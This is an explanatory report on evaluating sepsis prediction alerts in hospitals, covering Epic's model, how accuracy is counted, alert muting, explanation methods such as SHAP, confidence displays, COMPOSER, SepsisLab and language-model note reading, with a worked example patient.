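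Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, again without showing staff the scores. Over 198,494 visits and admissions, raising the threshold never brought the positive predictive value above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. They also found that acting on the score was worthwhile only for decisions that make sense at a low probability. By the threshold rule, that supports a quick look at Mrs. Keller more than a transfer to intensive care.

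In the table, 847 of the 860 unflagged stays (98.5%) are free of sepsis. That high figure mostly reflects how uncommon sepsis is, since 96.7% of all stays are free of it. The model also misses 13 cases, about two for every three it catches.

These averages also hide large differences by age. Among Tufts patients under 34, the model flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but caught only 35% of those with it. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but also flagged nearly a third of the patients without sepsis. Mrs. Keller is 71. In her age group, 7.0% of all stays and 13.7% of flagged stays involved sepsis, so an alert nearly doubled the probability of sepsis.

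### Counting stays and counting scores

The positive predictive value is 13% to 26% when researchers count stays and 2% to 4% when they count individual scores. Both ranges are correct, but they measure different things.

Suppose software scores a patient every 15 minutes, and the score stays above the alert threshold from midnight until noon, when the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. A study that counts by stay records one correct alert. A study that counts each of the 48 scores, and requires sepsis to follow within four hours, records the last 16 as correct and the 32 from before 8 a.m. as false. Another patient, who spends two days above the threshold and never develops sepsis, adds one false alert to the count by stay and 192 to the count by score.

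Counting by stay gives the model credit for very early alerts. At the Oregon site, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before sepsis. If an infection began on Thursday, an alert on Monday may have identified a frail patient, but it could hardly have detected the infection. Wong and colleagues suggest that the figure by stay suits decisions about the whole admission, such as adding someone to a watchlist. The four-hour figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether a patient is about to become septic.

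Neither figure equals the number of messages staff receive. The "69 to check" figure is too high because a hospital doesn't normally send a new message every 15 minutes, and the count of one alert per stay is too low if the system sends reminders.

The AUC can also drop when every score is counted separately. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by score, and argue that the usual method of counting by stay overstates the model's accuracy. In their by-stay analysis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, which left out any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay. But half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The median stay for patients with sepsis was nearly seven days.

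*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) explains that length of stay can also distort results because a longer stay produces more scores, which tends to raise the peak score by chance. The study applied a model trained on American intensive care data to 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The AUC was 0.67 when the researchers judged every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they judged one prediction at a set time before onset. The hourly AUC had been 0.84 on American patients.

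Other tests of Epic's second version found a much smaller gap between the two ways of counting. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC went from 0.89 by stay to 0.84 by score, with an eight-hour limit. Local retraining and the Tufts method may each explain part of the difference. Tufts calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay, beginning two hours after admission, so it compared patients who had been in hospital equally long. This is a harder test, and probably a fairer one for a patient like Mrs. Keller, who has been on the ward for two days.

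### What happens when repeat alerts are silent

Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common way to reduce interruptions, muting further alerts about a patient for eight hours once the patient's score reached 25. The AUC by score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

They think this happens because patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early. For example, a patient's score might pass the threshold at 10 a.m., and the patient might become septic at 8 p.m. The morning alert counts as false because sepsis doesn't follow within eight hours, and muting then blocks any new alert until 6 p.m. An alert from noon onward would count as correct, but the system sends nothing between noon and 6 p.m., so the analysis records misses.

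Alerts can still be useful with muting. A doctor who examined the patient at ten might still be watching at six, and a simulation can't account for that. When Wong and colleagues applied the same eight-hour rule to their own data, the number of alerts fell greatly, but the positive predictive value stayed low. Muting therefore reduces interruptions without making the remaining alerts more trustworthy, and it can remove the best-timed ones. A hospital could mute the pop-up or page but keep the current score visible on the patient list, with the time of the last alert beside it. Staff could then see that the patient's risk was still high and that a timer was holding back new alerts.

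### What further information has to do

A clinician who receives an alert like those at Tufts starts from a probability of about 14.5% that the alert is right. Further information from the alert or the clinician's own assessment is useful to the extent that it raises or lowers that probability.

Suppose a bedside finding, such as a newly rigid abdomen, is present in half of the flagged patients who have sepsis and a tenth of those who don't. These figures are invented for illustration. Among the 140 flagged patients, 10 of the 20 with sepsis and 12 of the 120 without it have the finding. So 10 of the 22 patients with the finding, or a little under half, have sepsis.

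The general method uses odds, the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. The odds after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the finding is in patients with the condition than in patients without it.

- Before the finding: 0.145 / 0.855 = 0.17
- After a finding five times likelier in sepsis: 0.17 × 5 = 0.85
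- Back to a probability: 0.85 / 1.85 = 46%

For Mrs. Keller, the invented thresholds were 2% for going to look at her, 25% for antibiotics and fluids, and 50% for intensive care. An alert alone supports only going to look. The alert and the finding together support antibiotics and fluids, and come close to supporting a transfer to intensive care. Among the 118 patients without the finding, 10 have sepsis, or about 8%, which is a reason to hold off on antibiotics and check again later.

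A bedside finding with a likelihood ratio of five can take a minute to check and is as informative as the alert, which uses 66 inputs. The alert fires in 62% of stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is also five, and it raised the probability of sepsis from 3.3% to 14.5%. But two findings count fully only if they are separate evidence. Pallor and low blood pressure often have the same cause, so multiplying by both likelihood ratios would overstate the risk.

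Doctors can also count the same evidence twice when an alert lists its reasons. Mrs. Keller's heart rate of 108 contributed to her score, so the 14.5% already accounts for it. Suppose a fast pulse is twice as likely in patients with sepsis as in those without it. If her doctor reads "heart rate 108" on the alert and counts it again, the doctor's estimate rises to 25%, just enough to start antibiotics, without any new information about her.

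Reasons are still useful for finding mistakes, such as a mistyped pulse. If the correct value had kept the score under the threshold, Mrs. Keller would have been one of the 860 unflagged patients, of whom about 1.5% have sepsis. The missed beta-blocker is less clear-cut. It makes the fast pulse weaker evidence of infection, but a patient who has missed one can also have a leaking bowel.

New evidence has to come from something the model didn't use, which isn't always easy to identify. Dutta and colleagues list the types of input to Epic's second version: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs given, procedures and previous use of care. These probably don't include a surgeon's remark that the join was difficult to make. They might include the held beta-blocker, since the model uses records of drugs given, but the list isn't detailed enough to tell.

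### Whether the alert is news

An alert can be correct but unhelpful if the doctor has already ordered blood cultures. Emergency doctors at Duke complained about this. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan to measure how much of the first version's accuracy came from such cases. The researchers scored the model three times, each time excluding more of the later predictions.

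| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

By the last measure, the model was no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suggested in a news release that some inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion. The shortage of data early in a stay also played a part, since the performance of a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51. A spokesperson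 for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations had published evidence that the model benefits patients.

The second version performs much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The lactate result deserves more weight because a lactate test was the first order in nearly half of the sepsis stays in Kamran and colleagues' study.

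These figures probably overstate how much warning clinicians get. An order is a late sign of suspicion, since a nurse may have worried for an hour before anyone entered it. The official onset time is later still. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. An alert that comes three hours before the official onset could therefore be four hours late by their judgment. Sepsis may look more obvious in a written case than on a busy ward, but an alert that comes hours before the official onset clearly doesn't necessarily give clinicians that much warning.

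The definition of sepsis could also make the alerts look worse than they are. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flagged a patient whose sepsis everyone missed, the study recorded a false alarm, although this is the most valuable alert the system could send. The Michigan team that measured version 1's AUC at 0.63 looked for a similar group and found 183 flagged patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, who had not received antibiotics in time.

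An alert could show what the team has already done, such as "blood cultures ordered at 1:15 p.m.," so the doctor would know at once whether the warning was new or reflected an earlier decision. A hospital could also withhold sepsis alerts for patients already being treated for sepsis.

### Stating the local record

Clinicians asked in interviews for proof that a tool works in their own hospital, and accuracy studies support that request because results vary between hospitals and units. At thresholds chosen to catch the same share of cases, alerts were right twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC over eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with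 more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A national average or the vendor's figure would mislead staff in many of these hospitals and units.

An alert that states how often it has been right should say what it counts and over what period, for example: "On this ward, about 1 in 7 patients flagged for the first time develops sepsis before discharge." At Tufts, about one flagged patient in seven develops sepsis during the stay, but only about one high score in 25 is followed by sepsis within eight hours. A doctor who mistook the second figure for the first would badly underestimate the patient's risk. The figure also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues report that 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis by the definition used to train the model, but only 6.8% by the definition behind US hospital quality reporting and 5.9% by the one used for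 public health surveillance.

None of these studies tested whether showing the figure changes what clinicians do. Some staff may see "1 in 7" and stop responding, even though that is far above the 2% that justified a look at Mrs. Keller. Showing the number beside a small, suitable action, such as repeating her measurements, might make this less likely.

The figure is also hard to keep accurate once an alert is live. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics that the patient would not otherwise have had, and those orders can make the patient count as a sepsis case, so the alert appears to have been right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their earlier levels. A silent trial before launch, like those at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, avoids the problem, but its results go out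 of date as patients and practice change. A hospital could repeat the trial whenever it retrains the model or changes the threshold, and print the trial's date beside the figure.

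## Where an alert's reasons, citations and confidence come from

A risk model usually produces only a score. Epic's sepsis model has 66 inputs, too many for anyone to trace the calculation by hand while an alert is waiting. The reasons on the screen come from a second program, which typically runs the model on altered versions of the patient's data and records how the score changes. These reasons are usually feature attributions, counterfactuals or rules. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* applied all three to the same deterioration model, which had 55 inputs.

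### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose a much smaller sepsis model has only two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Mrs. Keller's doctor orders a lactate test, and the result is high. The model puts her risk at 20%, compared with its average prediction of 4%. A feature attribution splits those 16 extra percentage points between heart rate and lactate.

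To do this, the software needs a prediction for each combination of inputs. A model can't run with a missing input, so the prediction for "lactate alone" uses her lactate and an average patient's heart rate.

| Mrs. Keller's own values used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4% |
| Lactate alone | 10% |
| Heart rate alone | 6% |
| Both | 20% |

The amount that lactate adds to the risk score depends on whether it enters the calculation first or second. SHAP, the most used attribution method, averages that amount over every possible order.

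| Order | Points added by lactate | Points added by heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 6 (from 4% to 10%) | 10 (from 10% to 20%) |
| Heart rate first | 14 (from 6% to 20%) | 2 (from 4% to 6%) |
| Average | 10 | 6 |

The alert would therefore show "lactate +10, heart rate +6", which add up to the 16-point rise. It would not show that abnormal lactate alone adds only 6 points and an abnormal heart rate alone adds only 2. The other 8 points appear only when both are abnormal, and SHAP gives half of them to each.

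Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method borrows a game theory rule for sharing winnings among cooperating players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each input as a player and the prediction as the payout. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. These conditions concern how to divide the prediction fairly and have no medical content.

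For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and v is the model's prediction when it uses the patient's own values for that group only. With two inputs, each weight is one half. With 66 inputs there are 2⁶⁶ groups, or about 74 quintillion, so software has to use shortcuts. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the original general-purpose shortcut assumes that the inputs are independent of each other and that the model is linear. Neither is true of most hospital models.

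*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive care patient with a predicted 84% risk of death. SHAP assigned 31 points to the ratio between two blood proteins, one that rises with inflammation and one that falls in severe illness.

### Counterfactuals and rules

A counterfactual explanation gives changes to the inputs that would have brought the score below the alert threshold. A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the score above it, whatever the values of the other inputs. Unlike SHAP values, both depend on where the hospital sets the threshold.

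| Alert threshold | Counterfactual for Mrs. Keller | Rule for Mrs. Keller |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | A normal lactate (6%) or a normal heart rate (10%) would have prevented the alert | If lactate is high and heart rate is fast, alert |
| 8% | A normal lactate (6%) would have prevented it; a normal heart rate (10%) would not | If lactate is high, alert |

Her SHAP values are 10 and 6 in both rows. At the lower threshold, the list would still show heart rate as a reason, although the alert would have fired without it. A nurse who suspects a mistaken pulse reading would learn more from the counterfactual, which shows whether correcting the reading would cancel the alert.

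When a model has many inputs, the software has to search for a counterfactual. The software in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* takes values from a random sample of 100 other patients and looks for the fewest replacements that bring the score below the 95th percentile of risk. In one example it replaced four inputs, lowering the heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen supply and raising the blood pressure. The rule for the same kind of case had four conditions, including a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and a heart rate above 92 at 25.8 hours.

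A counterfactual such as "a normal heart rate would have prevented the alert" is true of the model but easy to mistake for a treatment plan. Restarting Mrs. Keller's beta-blocker would slow her pulse and might stop the alert, but it would not treat a leaking bowel and could hide one of its signs.

### Why one patient can get several sets of reasons

All three kinds of reason describe the model. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but accept that an explanation has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. Most risk models learn correlations, some of which may be accidental. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a comparison of several models that predicted death in intensive care. The influence of individual inputs often didn't match medical theory, so a reason that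 seems medically wrong can still accurately describe how the model works.

An attribution also depends on its baseline. The 4% in the example is the average for a comparison group, and whoever sets up the software chooses that group. If the group were surgical patients who all had a pulse like Mrs. Keller's, the baseline would be 6%, heart rate would get nothing and lactate would get 14 points. In a group whose lactate was as high as hers, the baseline would be 10%, lactate would get nothing and heart rate would get 10 points. Her risk is 20% each time. A team could also use her readings from 6 a.m. as the baseline. The reasons would then show what had raised her score since that time, which is closer to the trends that clinicians ask for.

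When inputs move together, two models can also give almost the same prediction but different reasons for it. Suppose one model uses only mean blood pressure and another uses the average of mean and systolic pressure, on a suitable scale. Their scores are almost identical because the two pressures rise and fall together. If low blood pressure adds 9 points to Mrs. Keller's risk, the first model's explanation assigns all 9 to mean pressure. The second assigns 4.5 to each pressure, which puts both below heart rate, at 6 points. Heart rate would then replace blood pressure as the next reason on the screen after lactate. Grouping related inputs, so that all the blood pressure readings count as one reason, would avoid this.

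Correlated inputs also make the calculation itself less reliable. To estimate the score without one input, the software often swaps in a value from another patient and leaves the other inputs unchanged. This can create an impossible patient, such as one whose mean blood pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. The model never learned from such patients, so its scores for them mean little. Cinà and colleagues note that people can exploit this weakness to make SHAP give misleading reasons, and they recommend keeping unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

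Different attribution methods can disagree even with the same model, patient and baseline. Two simpler methods give different numbers for Mrs. Keller.

| Method | Lactate | Heart rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input alone to the baseline | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Remove each input from her full record | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| SHAP | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Each calculation is correct. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) attributes the disagreement to the methods' different goals. Some divide up the score, some measure how steeply it changes with each input, and others, such as the widely used LIME, fit a simple formula to the model's behavior near one patient. With two inputs, the three methods in the table always agree on which matters more, but with three or more, their rankings can also differ.

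Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most judged disagreement by the inputs at the top of each list, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these criteria into measures, including feature agreement, the share of top inputs that two lists have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only shared inputs in the same position. If one list reads lactate, heart rate, age and the other heart rate, lactate, temperature, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero. The Australian intensive care clinicians, who saw one pair of lists that could have scored at most 2/3, were mostly untroubled by the disagreement.

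Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations from different methods. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule to choose between them, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

How much explanation methods disagree varies widely between medical models. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found a correlation of at most 0.11 between the importance that different methods gave to inputs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and LIME both picked the heart's pumping strength, diabetes and age as the top three inputs. That ranking was for the model overall, so the methods could still differ for a particular patient. Agreement also doesn't show that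 the model is right, since both methods describe the same model.

### Validation before explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or fairness in decisions about individual patients. They accept that explanations can help show how a model behaves in general, but object that users usually can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, and fall back on intuition. They would rely instead on testing the model thoroughly on patients from the hospital where it was built and from elsewhere.

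Mrs. Keller's alert shows why this objection is serious. The reasons it lists, "Lactate +10, heart rate +6", fit sepsis well, but they would fit just as well if the alert were false, because a model that relies on lactate and heart rate also raises false alarms for patients with a high lactate and a fast pulse. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of true alerts and 90% of false ones come with a plausible list. A plausible list then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and raises the probability of sepsis from 14.5% to 15.2%, so a doctor who felt much surer after reading it would be mistaken.

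*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that people find it hard not to read a model's reasons as causes. They may then trust a model because its reasons match what they already believed, or reject a good model because its reasons conflict with medical knowledge. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that the bioethicist Boris Babic and colleagues call the resulting false impression of knowing how the model works "ersatz understanding".

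Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. If software highlights part of a scan, nobody can be sure that the model is responding to what the radiologist sees there, because a single pixel has no meaning. A blood glucose value in a patient's record has a meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it is correct and relevant. The invented figures above also support checking the reasons, which are most informative when they look wrong. If 5% of true alerts and 10% of false ones come with an implausible list of reasons, seeing such a list halves the odds of sepsis and lowers its probability from 14.5% to about 8%.

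Critics also point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, since a complex device can fail in ways that its user must recognize. They think trials and explanations can complement each other. Trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative, so developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial begins.

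Thorough testing is also less common than the validation-first position requires. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that studies of medical AI rarely test a model on outside data or report its uncertainty, so a hospital that relies on validation instead of explanations has to do that validation.

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* considers another option, building models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Cinà and colleagues recommend this where possible and cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as readable as an ordinary scoring chart. But users may not understand even a simple formula. The nurses in Brisbane complained that nobody could explain their early warning score.

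Only validation can establish that one alert in seven is right, which is the starting point for every decision about Mrs. Keller. But a list of reasons can reveal an error that no validation study can, such as a pulse of 80 that someone typed as 108 this afternoon. The benefit may be small on average. If 5 of the 140 alerts in the earlier Tufts example came from false readings and staff caught them all, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 14.3% to 14.8%. Those five patients, though, would avoid an unnecessary workup.

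### Five meanings of confidence

Clinicians who ask how confident a prediction is may get any of five quite different things.

| What "confidence" refers to | How it might appear | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | "68 out of 100" | Compare her with other patients |
| Calibrated probability | "20% risk of sepsis in this stay" | Compare her risk with a threshold for action |
| Positive predictive value | "1 in 7 alerts here is right" | Judge the alert before knowing anything else about her |
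| Interval | "20%, range 11% to 29%" | See whether more data could change the decision |
| Unfamiliar-patient warning | "Not enough comparable data to score" | Set the score aside and assess her without it |

The positive predictive value is an average over all patients whose scores pass the threshold, so it may not match any one patient's risk. Suppose a calibrated sepsis model has an alert threshold of 10%. Of 100 alerts, 80 are for patients with a 10% risk and 20 are for patients with a 60% risk. Eight patients in the first group and 12 in the second have sepsis, so the positive predictive value is 20%. A doctor who applied that figure to a patient who had just crossed the threshold would estimate her risk at twice its real value. If the hospital has the patient's calibrated probability, that is a better basis for decisions about her.

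A low probability doesn't mean low confidence. The model may have complete, recent data on Mrs. Keller and still put her risk at 20%, because 20 of every 100 patients like her develop sepsis. When the cardiothoracic staff asked for 75% confidence before an alert, they may have meant the patient's probability of sepsis, the alert's track record or the quality of the data.

An interval expresses how much the estimate itself might move. It matters most when it crosses a threshold for action. Starting antibiotics for Mrs. Keller made sense above 25%, so an estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22% leaves that decision alone. A range of 11% to 29% means that another test could change it. Some published measures of uncertainty carry no such information. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes an early version of SepsisLab, a sepsis prototype from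 Ohio State University. It recommended further tests when the entropy of the prediction passed a limit:

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy depends only on the predicted risk, p, and is highest when p is 50%. A predicted risk of 20% has the same entropy whether the patient's record is complete or nearly empty.

### A model that can decline to give a score

COMPOSER, a sepsis model built at the University of California San Diego, labels some patients "indeterminate" instead of scoring them (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). The software first condenses the patient's record into a set of numbers that depend less on missing data and local hospital habits. It then compares those numbers with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the new patient is too unlike both groups, the software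 labels the patient indeterminate. Otherwise, a third part of the model calculates the risk.

The comparison uses a method called conformal prediction. Roughly, the software measures how unusual each stored example is and finds the share that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If only 12 of 1,000 are, the share is 1.2%, and a system with a 5% cutoff would reject her as too unusual. A mistyped value, a largely empty record or a kind of patient the model wasn't trained on could cause this. The check should catch entries like the 700 °C body temperature in the Toronto records.

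Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive care at two health systems. It labeled about 20% of prediction windows indeterminate for patients without sepsis and about 8% for patients with sepsis. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic windows labeled indeterminate.

At the outside hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plainer neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. But the share of alarms that were right hardly changed, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plainer model, so nurses would be interrupted less often but would have little more reason to believe each alert. If both figures count the same alarms, the number of correct ones must also have fallen steeply, perhaps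 because the plainer model kept alerting staff to the same septic patients. COMPOSER's other parts may also explain some of the improvement. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports a positive predictive value of 20.1% at the threshold the hospital used in practice, which means about four in five alerts were false.

Staff also need to know how to respond when a patient is labeled indeterminate. The label was less common among patients with sepsis, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, so it makes sepsis less likely. But it isn't an all-clear, because a missing blood test could be the reason for it. Shashikumar and colleagues say the right response isn't obvious. They suggest separating indeterminate patients by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a high score with many gaps could prompt staff to order tests. They also caution that they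 didn't optimize the model for general wards. With three sets of readings a day, a patient like Mrs. Keller might often be labeled indeterminate.

### Naming the test that is missing

The later version of SepsisLab (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also recommends which test to do. Most models fill in missing test results with estimates and then treat the estimates as real results. SepsisLab gives each missing value a range as well as a best guess, and calculates how far that range could move the patient's score.

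A missing test adds uncertainty to the risk score roughly equal to the uncertainty in the test's result multiplied by how much the score changes per unit. Suppose Mrs. Keller has no lactate result, and the software's estimate could be off by about 1.5 units in either direction. If each unit changes her risk by 6 points, the missing lactate adds about 9 points of uncertainty. Her creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is also missing. If the estimate for it might be off by 0.5 units, and each unit changes her risk by 4 points, that adds 2 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the combined uncertainty is √(9² + 2²), or 9.2 points. Measuring lactate would cut this to 2 points, while measuring creatinine would only cut it to 9, so the software would rank lactate first.

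A clinician sees the risk as a line with a gray band around it, next to a ranked list of tests. Selecting a test shows how the line and band might change if someone ordered it. The test result is only the model's estimate until the laboratory sends the real one.

Missing data caused most of the uncertainty in the first 15 hours after admission, when few results were back. Yin and colleagues simulated patients who arrived with vital signs but no laboratory tests. On Ohio State's data, the AUC was 0.811 after adding 8% of the tests at random, 0.929 after adding the 8% that SepsisLab chose, and 0.934 with all the recorded data. The Microbiologist (2024) reports that the chosen data cut the uncertainty caused by missing values by 70%.

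These results probably overstate the system's performance. About 30% of the patients in the datasets had sepsis, roughly ten times the share at Tufts. When the software requested a test that nobody had done at that time, the researchers used an estimate based on the patient's other results. Such an estimate can't add the unexpected information that a real test might.

The test that most reduces the score's uncertainty may also not be the one that most helps the patient. SepsisLab chooses only among its model's 26 inputs, which are vital signs and laboratory tests. Mrs. Keller may most need an abdominal scan, which isn't one of them. *DECIDE-Lab*, a 2026 framework, selects tests by the value of their information, which depends on whether the result could change what the doctor does. Its examples are illustrations that nobody has yet calibrated on a group of patients. It also needs a good initial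 estimate of the patient's risk, because a modest error can move that estimate across a threshold for action.

### Language models that read the notes

Written notes contain much of the information that could change a doctor's mind about an alert, but most sepsis models don't use them. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to COMPOSER to read the notes. When the risk score is above 0.75, COMPOSER-LLM sends an alert as before. When the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and explains each sign it finds. A separate calculator uses those signs to rank the possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and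 the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The researchers tested it on emergency patients, first on past records and then live in two departments.

| | Past records: COMPOSER | Past records: with notes | Live: COMPOSER | Live: with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

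The share of correct alerts more than doubled while the system caught almost as many cases. The notes contain evidence that the original score didn't use, so they improved the alerts far more than a list of reasons could. However, 17% to 18% of these patients had sepsis, so alerts would be right less often on an ordinary ward. The language model did much worse when it had to identify sepsis from the notes by itself, with a sensitivity of 34% and a positive predictive value of 35%.

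Two clinicians on the research team also reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alerts may still have been useful, even though the patients did not have sepsis.

### Linking each statement to its source

A language model can also write a short summary to go with an alert, such as "Beta-blocker on hold since surgery. Bowel join difficult. More oxygen needed since this morning." Mrs. Keller's doctor would find all three facts useful, but has no time to search the record to confirm them. Citations link each statement to the entry it came from, for example in the medication record or the surgeon's operation note, so the doctor can check it quickly.

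In retrieval-augmented generation, a common approach, the software searches the record for relevant entries and passes them to the language model, each with an identifier and a time. The model writes the summary and attaches an identifier to every statement, and the software turns each identifier into a link to the entry. Ordinary code can confirm that the entry exists and that a number or date matches, but it can't easily confirm that a sentence means the same as the entry. For example, the link for "more oxygen needed" might lead to a real nursing note that only discusses stopping the oxygen. A second language model or a clinician has to compare the two. For the most important facts, a safer design copies the entry's original words instead of paraphrasing them.

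Shashikumar and colleagues observe that clinicians often copy and paste text, so the same sentence may appear in many notes. A citation for "abdomen soft" could therefore link to this afternoon's note even though the examination took place yesterday. It should instead link to the earliest entry with that wording and show when that entry was written.

When an alert cites a guideline, software can confirm that the guideline contains the recommendation and that the edition is current, but deciding whether the recommendation suits the patient takes clinical judgment. For example, following an accurately quoted recommendation to give fluids for sepsis could harm a patient whose heart can't handle them.

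To measure errors, reviewers split a summary into separate statements and check each one against the record. To measure omissions, they need a list of important facts, which clinicians should write before they see the summary so that it doesn't influence them. Suppose a summary of Mrs. Keller's record makes ten statements, and the record supports nine of them. Her clinicians had listed 12 important facts, and the summary includes eight. The error rate is 10% and the omission rate is 33%. Reviewers need both rates because a shorter summary will usually contain fewer errors but leave out more.

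The rates should also reflect how much harm a mistake could do. Leaving out the beta-blocker is a more serious mistake than leaving out Mrs. Keller's reading glasses because it could change her treatment. A second language model can grade thousands of summaries cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, so clinicians need to check a sample of its grades.

Citations help staff catch errors in an AI summary much more than omissions. A doctor who doubts a statement can follow its link and check it in seconds. If the summary leaves out a patient's beta-blocker, there is no link to follow, and the well-sourced facts it does include may make searching the full record seem unnecessary.

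## Whether clinicians understand and accept explanations, from experiments

A doctor who opens the reasons behind Mrs. Keller's alert may understand or misread them, like having them, believe the score more because of them, or change the patient's treatment. Researchers measure these responses separately.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | For Mrs. Keller's doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Questions with a right answer | Can tell that lactate raised the score more than heart rate did |
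| Preference | Choosing between designs, or rating them | Would rather have the list than not |
| Trust | Agreement with statements such as "I trust this prediction" | Believes the score |
| Acceptance | Change in a decision after seeing the advice | Starts antibiotics |

Understanding an explanation, trusting the alert and acting on it don't always go together. The doctor could fully understand the list, notice the fast pulse on it, remember that the beta-blocker was held, and trust the alert less. Another doctor might doubt the score but start antibiotics anyway because the hospital's protocol calls for them.

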